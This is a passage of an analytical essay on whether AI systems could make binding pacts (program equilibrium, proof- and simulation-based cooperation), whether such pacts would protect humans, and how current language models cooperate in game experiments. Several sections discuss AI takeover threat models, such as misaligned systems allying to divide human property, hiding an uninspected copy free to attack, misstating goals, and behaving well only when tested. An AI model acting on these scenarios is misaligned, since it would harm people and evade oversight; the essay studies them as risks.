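In Tennenholtz's setting, each player submits a program that receives the text of the other player's program and then cooperates or defects. The payoffs are those of the state-of-nature game divided by 1,000: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector, whose victim gets 0. Defection is no longer dominant, because submitting a different program can change what the other program does. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one per player, in which no player could gain by being the only one to switch programs.

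### Cooperating only with copies

Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. If one submits a different program, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

The arrangement breaks easily. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs. Companies that built their AI systems separately would have to agree on the exact text of the program in advance, and any later update could end the cooperation.

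Looser checks are easy to fool. In an interview on episode 49 of the podcast *AXRP* (2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which programs searched each other's code for particular words. As he remembers it, the winning program contained such words but defected anyway.

### Cooperating after finding a proof

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, designed a program called FairBot that bases its choice on how its opponent will behave instead of on the exact text of the opponent's code. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. As long as its rules of proof never lead to a false conclusion, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

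Two FairBots cooperate when they meet. This is less obvious because each one's choice depends on the other's, so we might expect both to search in circles, find no proof and defect. They cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a system of logic can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. The condition is hard to meet, because a system can't generally prove that its own proofs are reliable.

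The statement "both FairBots cooperate" meets this condition. If that statement had a proof, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates and would therefore cooperate, making the statement true. This reasoning uses only the programs' code, so the system can prove that if the statement has a proof, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the statement does have a proof. Both programs find it and cooperate.

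The proof is self-fulfilling, so the outcome depends on what a program tries to prove. A program might seem more trusting if it searched for a proof that its opponent will defect and cooperated unless it found one. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, report that two such programs defect against each other. They also prove that a version of FairBot defects against this program, which cooperates and gets a payoff of 0.

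FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. They also don't need unlimited time, because a version of Löb's theorem holds for programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length, if the limit is high enough.

FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, which earns it a payoff of 3 when defecting would earn it 5. Barasz and colleagues therefore prefer PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that always cooperate. Programs that can make firm agreements with one another may therefore still exploit anyone who cooperates unconditionally.

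### Cooperating after a simulation

A program could also simulate its opponent and do whatever the opponent does. Two programs of this kind would never finish, since each would have to simulate the other simulating it. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with a program that has a small probability of cooperating without running a simulation. The rest of the time, it simulates its opponent playing against this same program and copies the opponent's move.

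Suppose both players use this program with e = 0.1. One time in ten, the first program cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates the second, which follows the same rule and may simulate the first in turn, and so on. The chain takes nine simulations on average and exceeds 50 only about 0.5 per cent of the time. It can end only when a program cooperates without simulating the other. The program that ran that last simulation copies the cooperation, as does each program before it, so both players always cooperate.

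A program that always defected against this one would get a payoff of 5 a tenth of the time and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.4. A program that cooperated 90 per cent of the time would average about 2.9. With these payoffs, no program can average more than 3 against it as long as e is at most one third.

This method suits neural networks because a program can run another program that it can't interpret. It is also compatible with proof-based methods. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld's program and the proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other.

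Simulation is harder to use in larger groups. If three programs each simulated both of the others, each run would start 1.8 new simulations on average at e = 0.1. The tenth level alone would average about 357 simulations, and the process might never end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) avoid this in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many levels of simulation to run. Without shared random numbers, simulation can't sustain every agreement that Tennenholtz's method can.

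### Fair and unfair agreements

Tennenholtz also proved that programs can sustain any achievable set of payoffs that gives each player at least as much as it can guarantee itself when the others try to minimize its payoff. Every player submits the same program, which specifies what each player does and how to punish any player whose program differs.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee itself only 1, which leaves room for very unequal agreements. Oesterheld gives an example in the AXRP interview in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60 per cent of the time. With the payoffs used here, the first player gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and the second gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8. If the first player submitted a different program to seek better terms, it would get at most 1. It would lose by refusing as long as the second player cooperated more than a third of the time.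 Players have to accept worse terms when the others can punish them more severely.

Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, because a player whose opponent always defects can do no better than defect too. Duclaux and colleagues found equilibria with full, partial and no cooperation in a set of eight programs. They then simulated populations in which the more successful programs became more common. Every starting population they tried ended in full cooperation. With a set of ten programs, 97.5 per cent did. This is encouraging, though it depends on which programs are available at the start.

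### Cooperating because the other side thinks alike

AI systems might also cooperate without reading each other's code. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1983 that rational players facing the same problem should expect to make the same choice, much as two good students get the same answer to a sum. If they do, they will either both cooperate or both defect, so each should cooperate and get 3 instead of 1. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

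Its limit is that few opponents think exactly alike. Let s be the probability that the other player makes the same choice, whichever choice that is. For a player that treats its own choice as evidence about the other's, cooperating is worth 3s and defecting is worth s + 5(1 − s) = 5 − 4s. It should therefore cooperate only if

s > 5/7,

or about 71 per cent. At s = 0.8, cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting 1.8. At s = 0.6, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 2.6.

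Two copies of a model with the same instructions might easily pass this threshold, while systems from different companies might not. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) studies players that aren't exact copies but can observe how similar they are.

Causal decision theorists reject the whole inference, because they judge an action by what it brings about. When two players choose separately, neither choice affects the other, so the dominance argument applies and defecting is better whatever the other player does. A player's choice to cooperate may be evidence that the other is cooperating, but it doesn't cause the other to cooperate. Similarly, umbrellas on a street are evidence of rain, but leaving them at home wouldn't prevent it.

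Defenders of superrationality reply that when two copies run the same computation, the result determines both choices, so it makes no sense to hold one fixed while changing the other. This reply is more convincing for exact copies than for systems that are only similar, and nobody knows whether advanced AI systems would reason this way. The dispute largely doesn't arise for programs that read each other's code, because submitting a different program causes the other program to respond differently.

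### Merging two goals into one

The joint successor that Clifton suggested would go further than conditional cooperation, because it would leave no separate parties to break the agreement. Its goal could be a weighted sum of the goals of two systems, A and B:

w × (A's score) + (1 − w) × (B's score).

Suppose A could score 80 points from the resources of one region and 20 from those of another, and B could score 20 from the first and 80 from the second. If they split each region in half, each would score 50. A successor that weighted both goals equally would devote the first region to A's goal and the second to B's, so each would score 80.

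In this example, any w between 0.2 and 0.8 gives the same result. Above 0.8, the successor would use both regions for A's goal, and B would get nothing. The two systems would also have to agree on how to measure their scores. If B counted its achievements in units a tenth of the size, its scores would be ten times as high, and a successor with equal weights would pursue only B's goal. Each system would therefore have a reason to misrepresent what it wanted.

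Once the two systems had agreed on the goal, they could inspect the successor's design together and build it at a site they both guarded. They could then hand over their factories and computers gradually, so that neither risked much at any step, and finally shut themselves down. If this worked, it would solve the problem of shifting power, because it would no longer matter which of the two would have grown stronger.

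Checking the design would be difficult if the successor were more capable than its makers. A cautious system might want to prove in advance that every decision its successor made would be good. But Daniel Filan, the host of the AXRP interview, remarks that a system that could prove this could probably have made the decisions itself, and would hardly need the successor.

### Checking that a commitment is real

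Tennenholtz assumes that one shared computer runs all the programs. Without a computer that both sides trust, an AI system could show one program and run another. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if every player can change its behaviour without changing what the others see, only the outcomes of the ordinary game remain. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Some chips can produce a signed record of the software loaded on them, but the other side would have to trust the chip's maker.

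Even the right code might reveal little about how a system will behave, because a neural network's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers that nobody can yet interpret well. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be impossible to prove anything about what a large network will do. Systems could simulate each other instead, but each would have to give a working copy of itself to a possible enemy, which could search it for weaknesses. Limited tests would expose less of each system, but a system that recognised the tests might behave well only during them.

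Inspection doesn't have to be perfect to discourage cheating. Suppose honest systems always pass, and a disguised defector passes with probability f, getting 5 if it passes and 1 if it is caught. It can expect 5f + (1 − f) = 1 + 4f, which is more than the 3 it would get by cooperating only if f is above one half. But if a successful betrayal were worth 21 instead of 5, a 10 per cent chance of passing would make cheating as good as cooperating. Inspection therefore has to be most reliable when a surprise attack would be decisive.

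Programs can also clash, as rigid demands can in bargaining. If each player submits a version of Tennenholtz's program with the 60 per cent terms in its own favour, the programs differ, so both players get 1. A player that commits first, and makes sure the other knows, can do better, because the other must then either accept those terms and get 1.8 or refuse and get 1. Both players therefore have a reason to commit early, before they know enough about each other to avoid a clash.

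An AI system could bind one copy of itself to cooperate and hide another that remained free to attack. Reading the first copy's code would not reveal the second. The danger would be smaller if the hidden copy controlled few resources, so inspectors could concentrate on large data centres and factories. Human owners could also undo a commitment by retraining the AI system without its consent.

### Experiments with language models

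Language models can already read and write simple programs for such games. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and disguised the strategies' names, and 84 per cent of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models in general did worse on strategies that involved chance.

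In another experiment, pairs of agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The programs played ten rounds, after which each agent could read its opponent's program and write a new one, until each agent had written ten programs. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often but didn't score much higher than those opponents. The honest agents scored moderately lower than the other two kinds when playing against them.

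Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated what would happen if the more successful kinds of agent became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, an entirely honest population and an entirely deceptive one were both stable. In a second game, players collected coins on a grid and could take coins meant for their opponent, who then lost 2 points. The agents that simply maximised their score took over in this game.

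It is hard to tell how much of the cooperation came from reading code. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first set of ten rounds and later relied more on past moves, as tit for tat does. Strategies like tit for tat are also common in the text that models learn from. More importantly, the models read short programs, not each other. Each program bound the model that wrote it for only ten moves, after which the model could choose differently.

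AI systems might inspect more complicated programs by using language models as approximate interpreters of other players' strategies, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes. This would be more practical than formal proof but less certain. Duclaux and colleagues used agents based on Anthropic's Claude models to write most of their 159,000 lines of computer-checked mathematics in about two months. The proofs cover how their programs would play against one another, although a few results depend on an unsolved problem in logic. In their simulations, cooperation generally increased as the programs had more information about each other. But those programs were simple enough to define in a few lines, and proving anything similar about a neural network would be much harder.

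### Why humans can't show their code

Even if AI systems overcame these obstacles, people could not easily join their agreements, because people have no source code to share. An AI system could study a person's past behaviour, but it couldn't read her intentions directly or run an exact copy of her to see whether she would keep her word.

In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld suggests that human institutions come closer, because constitutions and laws are public rules about what a government will do. However, a parliament can repeal a law and officials can ignore it. People could also let an AI system make commitments for them. Oesterheld imagines a charity that publishes the code of the system that allocates its money. Other AI systems could check that code, but they would know that the people running the charity could replace it. To make the promise as firm as one between machines, those people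 would have to give up the power to replace the code.

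## Whether a pact among AI systems would protect humans

People might not need to join an agreement among AI systems to benefit from it. A tourist has no say in a country's laws but can still rely on its police. If AI systems agreed to respect property, they might respect everyone's, including the property of people too weak to defend it.

### Would robbing humans set a dangerous precedent?

Some optimists argue that AI systems would respect human property for selfish reasons. Each system would benefit from protection against theft by other AI systems, and each can expect newer systems to overtake it. If strong AI systems seized what humans own, any system that was falling behind would have reason to expect the same treatment. People have a similar reason not to seize the savings of everyone over 80, since they expect to grow old themselves.

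Suppose an AI system owns 100 units of wealth and would gain 5 more by joining other systems in stealing humans' property. Let x be the chance that it later loses everything because it took part. Theft is worthwhile only if 105(1 − x) is more than 100, so a 5 per cent risk is enough to deter it. But if the system owns 10 units and would gain 100, only a risk above 91 per cent would deter it. The argument is therefore weakest early on, when humans still own nearly everything, and strongest once AI systems have legally become much richer than humans.

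In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AI systems could take from humans and still be completely reliable in their dealings with each other. Similarly, if a man takes eggs from a hen in his barn, his neighbours don't conclude that he is a thief. Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason for two AI systems dividing up resources to decide that most of Earth belongs to humans, if humans couldn't put up much of a fight.

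If they are right, x is close to zero. That depends on whom AI systems protect.

Abraham Lincoln used the precedent argument against slavery in a private note, probably written in 1854. If lighter skin gives a man the right to enslave others, he wrote, then the first person he meets with lighter skin than his own may enslave him. If the right comes from superior intellect, anyone cleverer may enslave him. The logic is sound, but it didn't worry slaveholders much, because in practice their rule divided people by race and they didn't expect it to be applied to them.

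A rule that excludes some group can therefore last if the line it draws is easy to recognise and those it protects are confident that they will never cross it. "The strong may rob the weak" fails this test because any AI system might become weak. People who protect the savings of the old are in a similar position, since they expect to grow old. "AI systems may rob living creatures" passes the test because no AI system expects to become human. A rule that protects every system that signed the pact, however outdated it becomes, also passes.

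Yudkowsky and Soares therefore seem right that AI systems could have a stable rule that leaves humans out, but it is less certain that they would adopt one. If they developed gradually under human law, they would already share rules that protect people, and a system that proposed different ones would risk exposing itself to humans and to rivals that preferred the old rules. But even a well-established convention can change quickly if everyone can agree on a date, as when Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right one morning in September 1967. AI systems could agree on new rules in advance and start using them once humans could no longer interfere.

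### Who would be next?

A model of political purges allows a more precise test of the "next in line" argument. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) studies groups whose members have different amounts of power and can't make binding promises. Under majority rule, any subgroup with more than half of the group's power can expel the rest, who lose everything. In the simplest version, the survivors share the group's resources in proportion to their power, so each member wants to belong to the least powerful coalition that can win and last.

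Members also look ahead, so none of them supports an expulsion if they expect to be expelled next. A coalition is self-enforcing if no subgroup could expel the others and then hold together itself.

Suppose humans have a power of 0.1, and AI systems A and B have 5 and 5.05. The total is 10.15, so a majority is more than 5.075, and B can't win alone. A and B together could expel humans. But B would then have more than half of the remaining power and could expel A, so A refuses. Humans won't join either system against the other, because their partner would then expel them. All three therefore survive, although humans have less than 1 per cent of the power and neither AI system cares about them.

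Small changes can remove this protection.

| Power of humans | Power of AI systems | Who survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 and 5.05 | Everyone |
| 0.1 | 4 and 5 | The stronger AI system |
| 0.1 | 5 and 5 | Both AI systems |
| 0.1 | 4, 5 and 6 | All three AI systems |
| 1.5 | 4, 5 and 6 | Humans and the two weaker AI systems |

In the second row, the stronger system has a majority by itself, so it expels everyone else. In the third, neither system could expel the other once humans were gone, so both can expel humans without risking being expelled later. If two AI systems are each stronger than humans, humans are safe only if the systems differ in power, but by no more than the humans' power.

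With three AI systems, humans may need much more power. Systems with powers of 4, 5 and 6 can form a stable group without humans, because none has a majority of the power and no two of them could trust each other after expelling the third. But humans with a power of 1.5 can form a stable group with the two weaker systems and expel the strongest. The weaker systems prefer this because they each get a larger share. This requires humans to have a power of at least 1, ten times what they had in the first row.

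Binding promises would also remove the humans' protection in the first row. If B could commit itself never to expel A, the two would expel humans at once. Requiring a two-thirds majority for any expulsion seems to protect the weak, but it would have the same effect. A and B together would still have 99 per cent of the power, enough to expel humans, but B could no longer expel A afterwards, so A could safely join B in expelling them.

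In this model, weak parties are safe when they can tip the balance between strong parties that can't make binding promises to each other. AI systems that can read each other's code might be able to make such promises. Humans could therefore be safer if peace among AI systems rested on mutual suspicion rather than trust.

The model leaves out the losses involved in expelling someone, uncertainty about how powerful each member is, and changes in power. In the first example, B could expel everyone if it grew by just 1 per cent while the others stayed the same, and AI systems have tended to improve much faster than that. Uncertainty about who was stronger might help humans, because A would hesitate to expel anyone if it couldn't rule out being expelled next. But such precise calculations are a poor basis for human safety, since a small shift in power could reverse the result.

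### Would AI systems with different goals unite against humans?

Some people hope to control powerful AI systems by setting them against each other, for instance by rewarding one system for reporting another's plots. Systems that don't share humanity's goals probably don't share each other's either, so they seem to have little reason to be loyal to each other.

In the forum essay *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Thane Ruthenis argues that such AGIs could ally without any loyalty to each other, because they would negotiate with each other much faster than with people. He imagines a tribe whose land attracts two rival industrial nations. A member of the tribe offers to help one nation trap the other. But the nations meet each other far more often than they meet her, and the one she approached hints to its rival that the tribe dislikes it, to gain an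 advantage in their talks. The rival grows suspicious, eventually works out her plan and makes the first nation a better offer. The two nations reach a deal at the tribe's expense, even though they hate each other more than they dislike the tribe.

Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that humans couldn't take part in agreements among superintelligences because humans can't reason reliably about such systems' code. He would expect 20 superintelligences with different goals to cooperate with each other but not with humanity. One of them could teach people how to check the others' promises, but Ruthenis points out that it would gain little from adding another party to share the resources with. People might also be unable to tell whether it was teaching them honestly.

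A pact between strong powers can either harm or protect a weaker one that had no part in making it. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, rival European powers agreed on rules for claiming African territory without any African state taking part. In 1896, Britain and France agreed to keep their armies out of central Siam, now Thailand, because each preferred a neutral country to a border with the other. Siam never became a colony, though it lost large territories at its edges. AI systems that could inspect each other's plans might have less use for a neutral zone than Britain and France did.

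Forming an alliance could also be harder than Ruthenis suggests. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes two copies of Anthropic's model Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen. Neither can easily tell whether the other is a partner or a competitor. The paper predicts that AI systems in this position would hedge and protect themselves, as people do. It also suggests that systems with different goals could work together if one gave the other only limited permissions and let it use some resources for its own purposes. That might be enough for routine business, but partners in a takeover would probably have to trust each other with much more dangerous powers.

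A reader of Ruthenis's essay replies that partly aligned AI systems might form their own coalition. These systems would share some concern for humanity, while the misaligned ones might share only an enemy. He compares the two groups to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War. The comparison is imperfect, since the Allies won with the help of Stalin's Soviet Union, which had little in common with the democracies. But it seems reasonable to expect some alliances to include humans if many AI systems care about them.

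Even AI systems that care about humans might each leave protecting them to the others. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* calls care for humans a public good, because when one AI system helps humans, every other system that cares about them benefits too. Suppose protecting humans takes 5 units of resources, and each of ten AI systems would give up at most 2 to have it done. None would do it alone, but if they agreed to split the burden equally, each would give up only half a unit. In this case, a pact would save humans who would die if the systems merely left each other in peace.

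Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that humans could survive among several superintelligences if a "critical mass" of them were aligned. Whether many systems are safer than one depends on how large that critical mass has to be. In the earlier example of 20 systems, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being friendly, at least one friendly system is likely. But if humans survive only when more than half are friendly, their chance of survival is less than one in a million, compared with 10 per cent under a single dominant AI.

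If each system instead has a 60 per cent chance of being friendly, a majority of the 20 will be friendly about 76 per cent of the time. Having many AI systems is then safer than having one, even if a majority decides. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein worry that in a world with many AI systems, a lasting war between them could harm humans by accident. But humans are also under threat if the systems avoid war by dividing up what humans own.

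### When do the strong take care of the weak?

Economists have studied why rulers and bandits often leave their victims enough to live on. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies this research to a superintelligence that makes paperclips, wants the zinc that humans produce and gives no weight to human welfare. At first, governments can punish theft, so the superintelligence buys the zinc. Thompson then removes the humans' protections one by one.

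In his second case, no government can punish the superintelligence, but people can move to territory that a rival controls. Suppose it could steal 100 units of zinc this year, but people would then leave and it would get only 10 in each later year. Alternatively, it could take 40 every year without driving them away. With a discount factor of d, restraint is at least as good if

d × (100 − 10) ≥ 100 − 40,

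which means that d must be at least two-thirds. Thompson expects superintelligences to meet conditions like this easily because they have no natural lifespan and so have reason to care about the distant future.

In the third case, people have nowhere to go, either because there is only one superintelligence or because several have agreed not to compete. Theft still reduces later production, since people who lose everything have little reason to keep working. The economist Mancur Olson used a similar argument to explain why a secure dictator may prefer steady taxes to plunder. Thompson applies this reasoning even to slavery, arguing that a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if these made its slaves productive enough.

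In the last case, a superintelligence has only one chance to steal and no stake in what humans do afterwards. Humans can respond by producing only what they need to live on, which leaves little worth taking. To get more zinc, the superintelligence has to pay in advance and wait. If the zinc is worth 10 to it and ignoring humans is worth 6, it will pay as long as the delay reduces the zinc's value by no more than 40 per cent. Thompson bases this case on the economist Peter Leeson's research into banditry in precolonial west central Africa.

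Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can neither punish the superintelligence nor escape from it, and it is also impatient. A powerful, selfish AI system therefore wouldn't always take everything at once, but this holds only as long as the system wants something that humans produce. Thompson relies on comparative advantage to argue that it would, but comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that human work is worth more than the land and energy people need to live.

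Suppose the superintelligence collects 40 units a year from humans but could get 60 by using their land for machines. Removing the people and building the machines would take 100 units. The extra 20 units a year are worth 20/(1 − d) in total, where d is the system's discount factor, so the system gains by replacing people if d is above 0.8. A less patient system would keep taxing them. Patience, which protects humans in Thompson's model, would therefore endanger them here.

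*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* argues that competition between AI systems affects the price of what humans supply but doesn't create demand for it. Once AI systems no longer depend on humans, human cooperation is worth nothing to them, so competition between them can't protect people, however many systems there are. Before that point, competition does help people, and a pact could remove that benefit. If two superintelligences agreed on how much to take from people, nobody would gain by switching from one to the other. People would probably survive, but with less wealth and no control.

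Thompson also considers a superintelligence that needs nothing humans make but harms them through a side effect, such as pollution. He suggests that humans might pay it to stop. By then, they would have to pay with something other than their work.

### Would owning capital protect people?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether people would lose economic power as Kulveit and colleagues expect. Wages would disappear, but by default some humans would still earn a significant income from assets such as land, data centres or shares in AI companies.

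*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares people in that position to Europe's landowning aristocracy on the eve of the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, and the new factories and railways needed enormous investment. They still lost their dominance within a century or two, peacefully in many countries. Most of the growth came from new kinds of business that they didn't own and couldn't easily buy into. Factory owners also knew better than landlords what a site was worth for industry, so they kept much of the profit from building there. Even investors in the new companies had little control over the managers who ran them.

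AI systems could grow rich in the same way. Suppose humans own everything at first, and the economy doubles ten times. Each time, part of the new wealth goes to the existing owners in proportion to what they own, and the rest goes to AI systems that start new businesses or keep some of what they earn.

| Share of new wealth that goes to existing owners | Humans' share of all wealth after ten doublings | Growth in humans' wealth |
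|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 974 times |
| 90% | 60% | 613 times |
| 50% | 6% | 58 times |

Ownership protects people's comfort better than their control. Even in the last row, humans are much richer than before, but AI systems own nearly everything. The essay's forecast is similar, with living standards rising as human influence falls. In that forecast, people's political power lasts longer than their economic power, and their survival depends partly on how fiercely AI systems compete for the resources people need.

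It also protects only those who own something. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses an argument that AI would freeze today's inequality. If nobody can get ahead by working and everyone has equally good AI investment advice, all fortunes grow at the same rate. In the last row of the table, someone who started with $3,000 would end up with about $173,000. At a 5 per cent return, that would bring in $8,650 a year, far less than the $35,000 needed to rent farmland in the earlier example of upkeep costs, but far more than the $440 needed for factory-made food. Someone who started with nothing would need help from other people or from the state.

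People could also lose property without any theft. AI systems might persuade them to sign bad contracts, or lobby for laws that shift wealth to machines. A person who lost 2 per cent of her wealth this way every year would have about 13 per cent left after a century, if her wealth didn't otherwise grow. A pact that strictly enforced every contract would make such losses permanent.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that legal ownership would mean much. They imagine a city where mice legally own most of the property and make the big decisions by running across a board with the options written on it. They can't say when or how this arrangement would end, but they expect the city's humans to gain nearly all the real power.

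The comparison is unfair to people, who can understand contracts and hire advisers, including AI ones. Young children can do neither, yet many keep inherited property for years because guardians manage it and courts supervise the guardians. Some British aristocratic families are still very rich, long after losing most of their political power. Industrialists who wanted secure property rights for themselves had little reason to attack the laws that protected old estates.

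These examples support the precedent argument, but in each case the owners and those who enforced the law belonged to the same society. Judges have children, and a nineteenth-century factory owner might hope his daughter would marry a lord. If AI systems ran the courts and the police, human property would be safe only if those systems had a reason to recognize humans as owners.

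## How present AI systems cooperate and defect

Researchers have tested whether language models cooperate or defect, mostly in simple games played for points. These experiments are fairly direct evidence about whether more capable models cooperate more, but much weaker evidence about whether humans could live alongside far more powerful AI systems.

### Does reasoning reduce cooperation?

Some language models answer at once, while "reasoning" models first write out intermediate steps. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared the two kinds. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players each have 100 points and can keep them or give them to the other player, who receives double. Each gets 200 if both give and 100 if both keep, but a player who keeps while the other gives gets 300. Each model played 100 times.

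| Developer and models | Cooperated without reasoning | Cooperated with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 95 | 16 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking) | 96 | 3 |
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 3 | 0 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking) | 100 | 96 |

The reasoning model in every pair cooperated less, but how much less varied greatly. Claude cooperated nearly every time even with reasoning, while DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning. How a developer trains its models therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether they reason.

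A second test used the same model throughout. Four players could each keep 100 points or put them into a fund, which the game doubled and divided equally among them. GPT-4o contributed 96 per cent of the time when it answered directly, but only 33 per cent of the time when it had to write 15 reasoning steps first. The instructions didn't tell it to maximise its own points, but one of the plans it wrote ended with a step about ensuring its self-interest.

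Groups of four played this game for ten rounds and could gain at most 4,000 points by cooperating rather than keeping everything. Groups of only GPT-4o gained 3,932 points on average, while groups of only o1 gained 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by taking advantage of GPT-4o's contributions, but groups with more o1 players earned less in total. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found a similar tendency in a game where players could pay to punish those who didn't contribute. Reasoning models contributed less and were more likely to avoid paying for punishment.

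Among newer models, the gap between those that reason before answering and those that don't has largely disappeared, because both defect. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four one-off dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. The five newer models, among them GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, nearly always defected, with or without reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

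That result is less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers told every model to maximise its own points. In a one-off dilemma, a model must defect to follow that instruction competently. An AI assistant bargaining for its user would be in a similar position. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* that assistants which each serve their own user well can still produce a poor result for everyone.

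### What happens when cooperation pays

Tewolde and colleagues then changed the games so that a selfish player could have a reason to cooperate. In one version, the same two players met repeatedly, with an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one. In another, players changed partners every round but could see each new partner's record. Players could also hand their decision to a mediator whose plan was public, or sign a contract that moved points between them depending on what they did. The models proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use. Like Salib and Goldstein's courts, a contract could remove the dilemma by making a lone defector compensate its victim.

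In the table, 0 per cent means that the models earned what they would if everyone defected, and 100 per cent means that they earned what they would if everyone cooperated. The last column gives the result of a calculation in which higher-scoring models gradually replaced the others.

| Version of the games | All six models equally common | After higher-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| One-off game | 7% | 2% |
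| Repeated game with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Changing partners with visible records | 32% | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

These results are the best experimental support so far for the idea that capable AI systems will cooperate when it serves their interests. In the one-off games, selection drove out the more cooperative models. When the games included repetition, mediators or contracts, selection favoured cooperation. GPT-4o, the most generous model in the one-off games, did worst under all three of these conditions.

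The weak result for changing partners is more worrying, since AI systems in a large economy would often deal with strangers. Visible records can in theory sustain full cooperation, but the models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. Giving the models more information, including how a partner's earlier partners had behaved, cut the score from 32 to 23 per cent.

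Several models also had trouble with the stag hunt, or assurance game. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to settle on the better of its two equilibria. This problem could matter outside the laboratory, because Salib and Goldstein's case for peace through trade depends on humans and AI systems reaching the better equilibrium.

The contracts worked so well partly because the researchers' software enforced them and no player could attack it. The courts in Salib and Goldstein's proposal could fail to enforce contracts or come under attack.

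Models from different companies can also behave quite differently under the same rules. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered such models in repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments against classic strategies such as tit for tat. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, as in the experiments with code-reading models. After each of five phases, players with higher scores became more common.

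Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this seriously harmed them. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which took part in only one tournament, was the most willing to resume cooperation after an opponent had exploited it. It nevertheless did better than OpenAI's model when the two played each other. The more advanced models generally scored higher than the basic ones, but they didn't consistently cooperate more.

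The tournaments varied the chance that a match would end after each round. With these payoffs, selfish players can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least one half. That condition is met when the chance of ending is 10 or 25 per cent, but not when it is 75 per cent. The models often mentioned the chance of ending when they explained their moves, but they didn't always reason well about it.

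In one match with a 25 per cent chance of ending after each round, Gemini faced a forgiving version of tit for tat. After three rounds, Gemini noted that its opponent had defected twice and chose to keep defecting. But this opponent defects only after the other player has defected, so Gemini had defected first. Returning to cooperation would have earned it more on average. A better player would have seen this, which is a small example of how intelligence can favour cooperation.

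These tournaments used small models that are now old, and the researchers ran each design only once, so the differences between companies may not apply to their newer systems.

A model that does well at the prisoner's dilemma may still coordinate poorly. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews 15 studies that compare language models with people. One of them, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), found that models including GPT-4 did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models did worse than people in a game where two players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one.

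### Sharing a fishery

GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether models can avoid destroying a shared resource. *Theory of Scene* (2026) sets out the rules. A lake holds up to 100 units of fish. In each of up to 12 rounds, every agent decides how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. The fishery collapses if the stock falls below 5 units.

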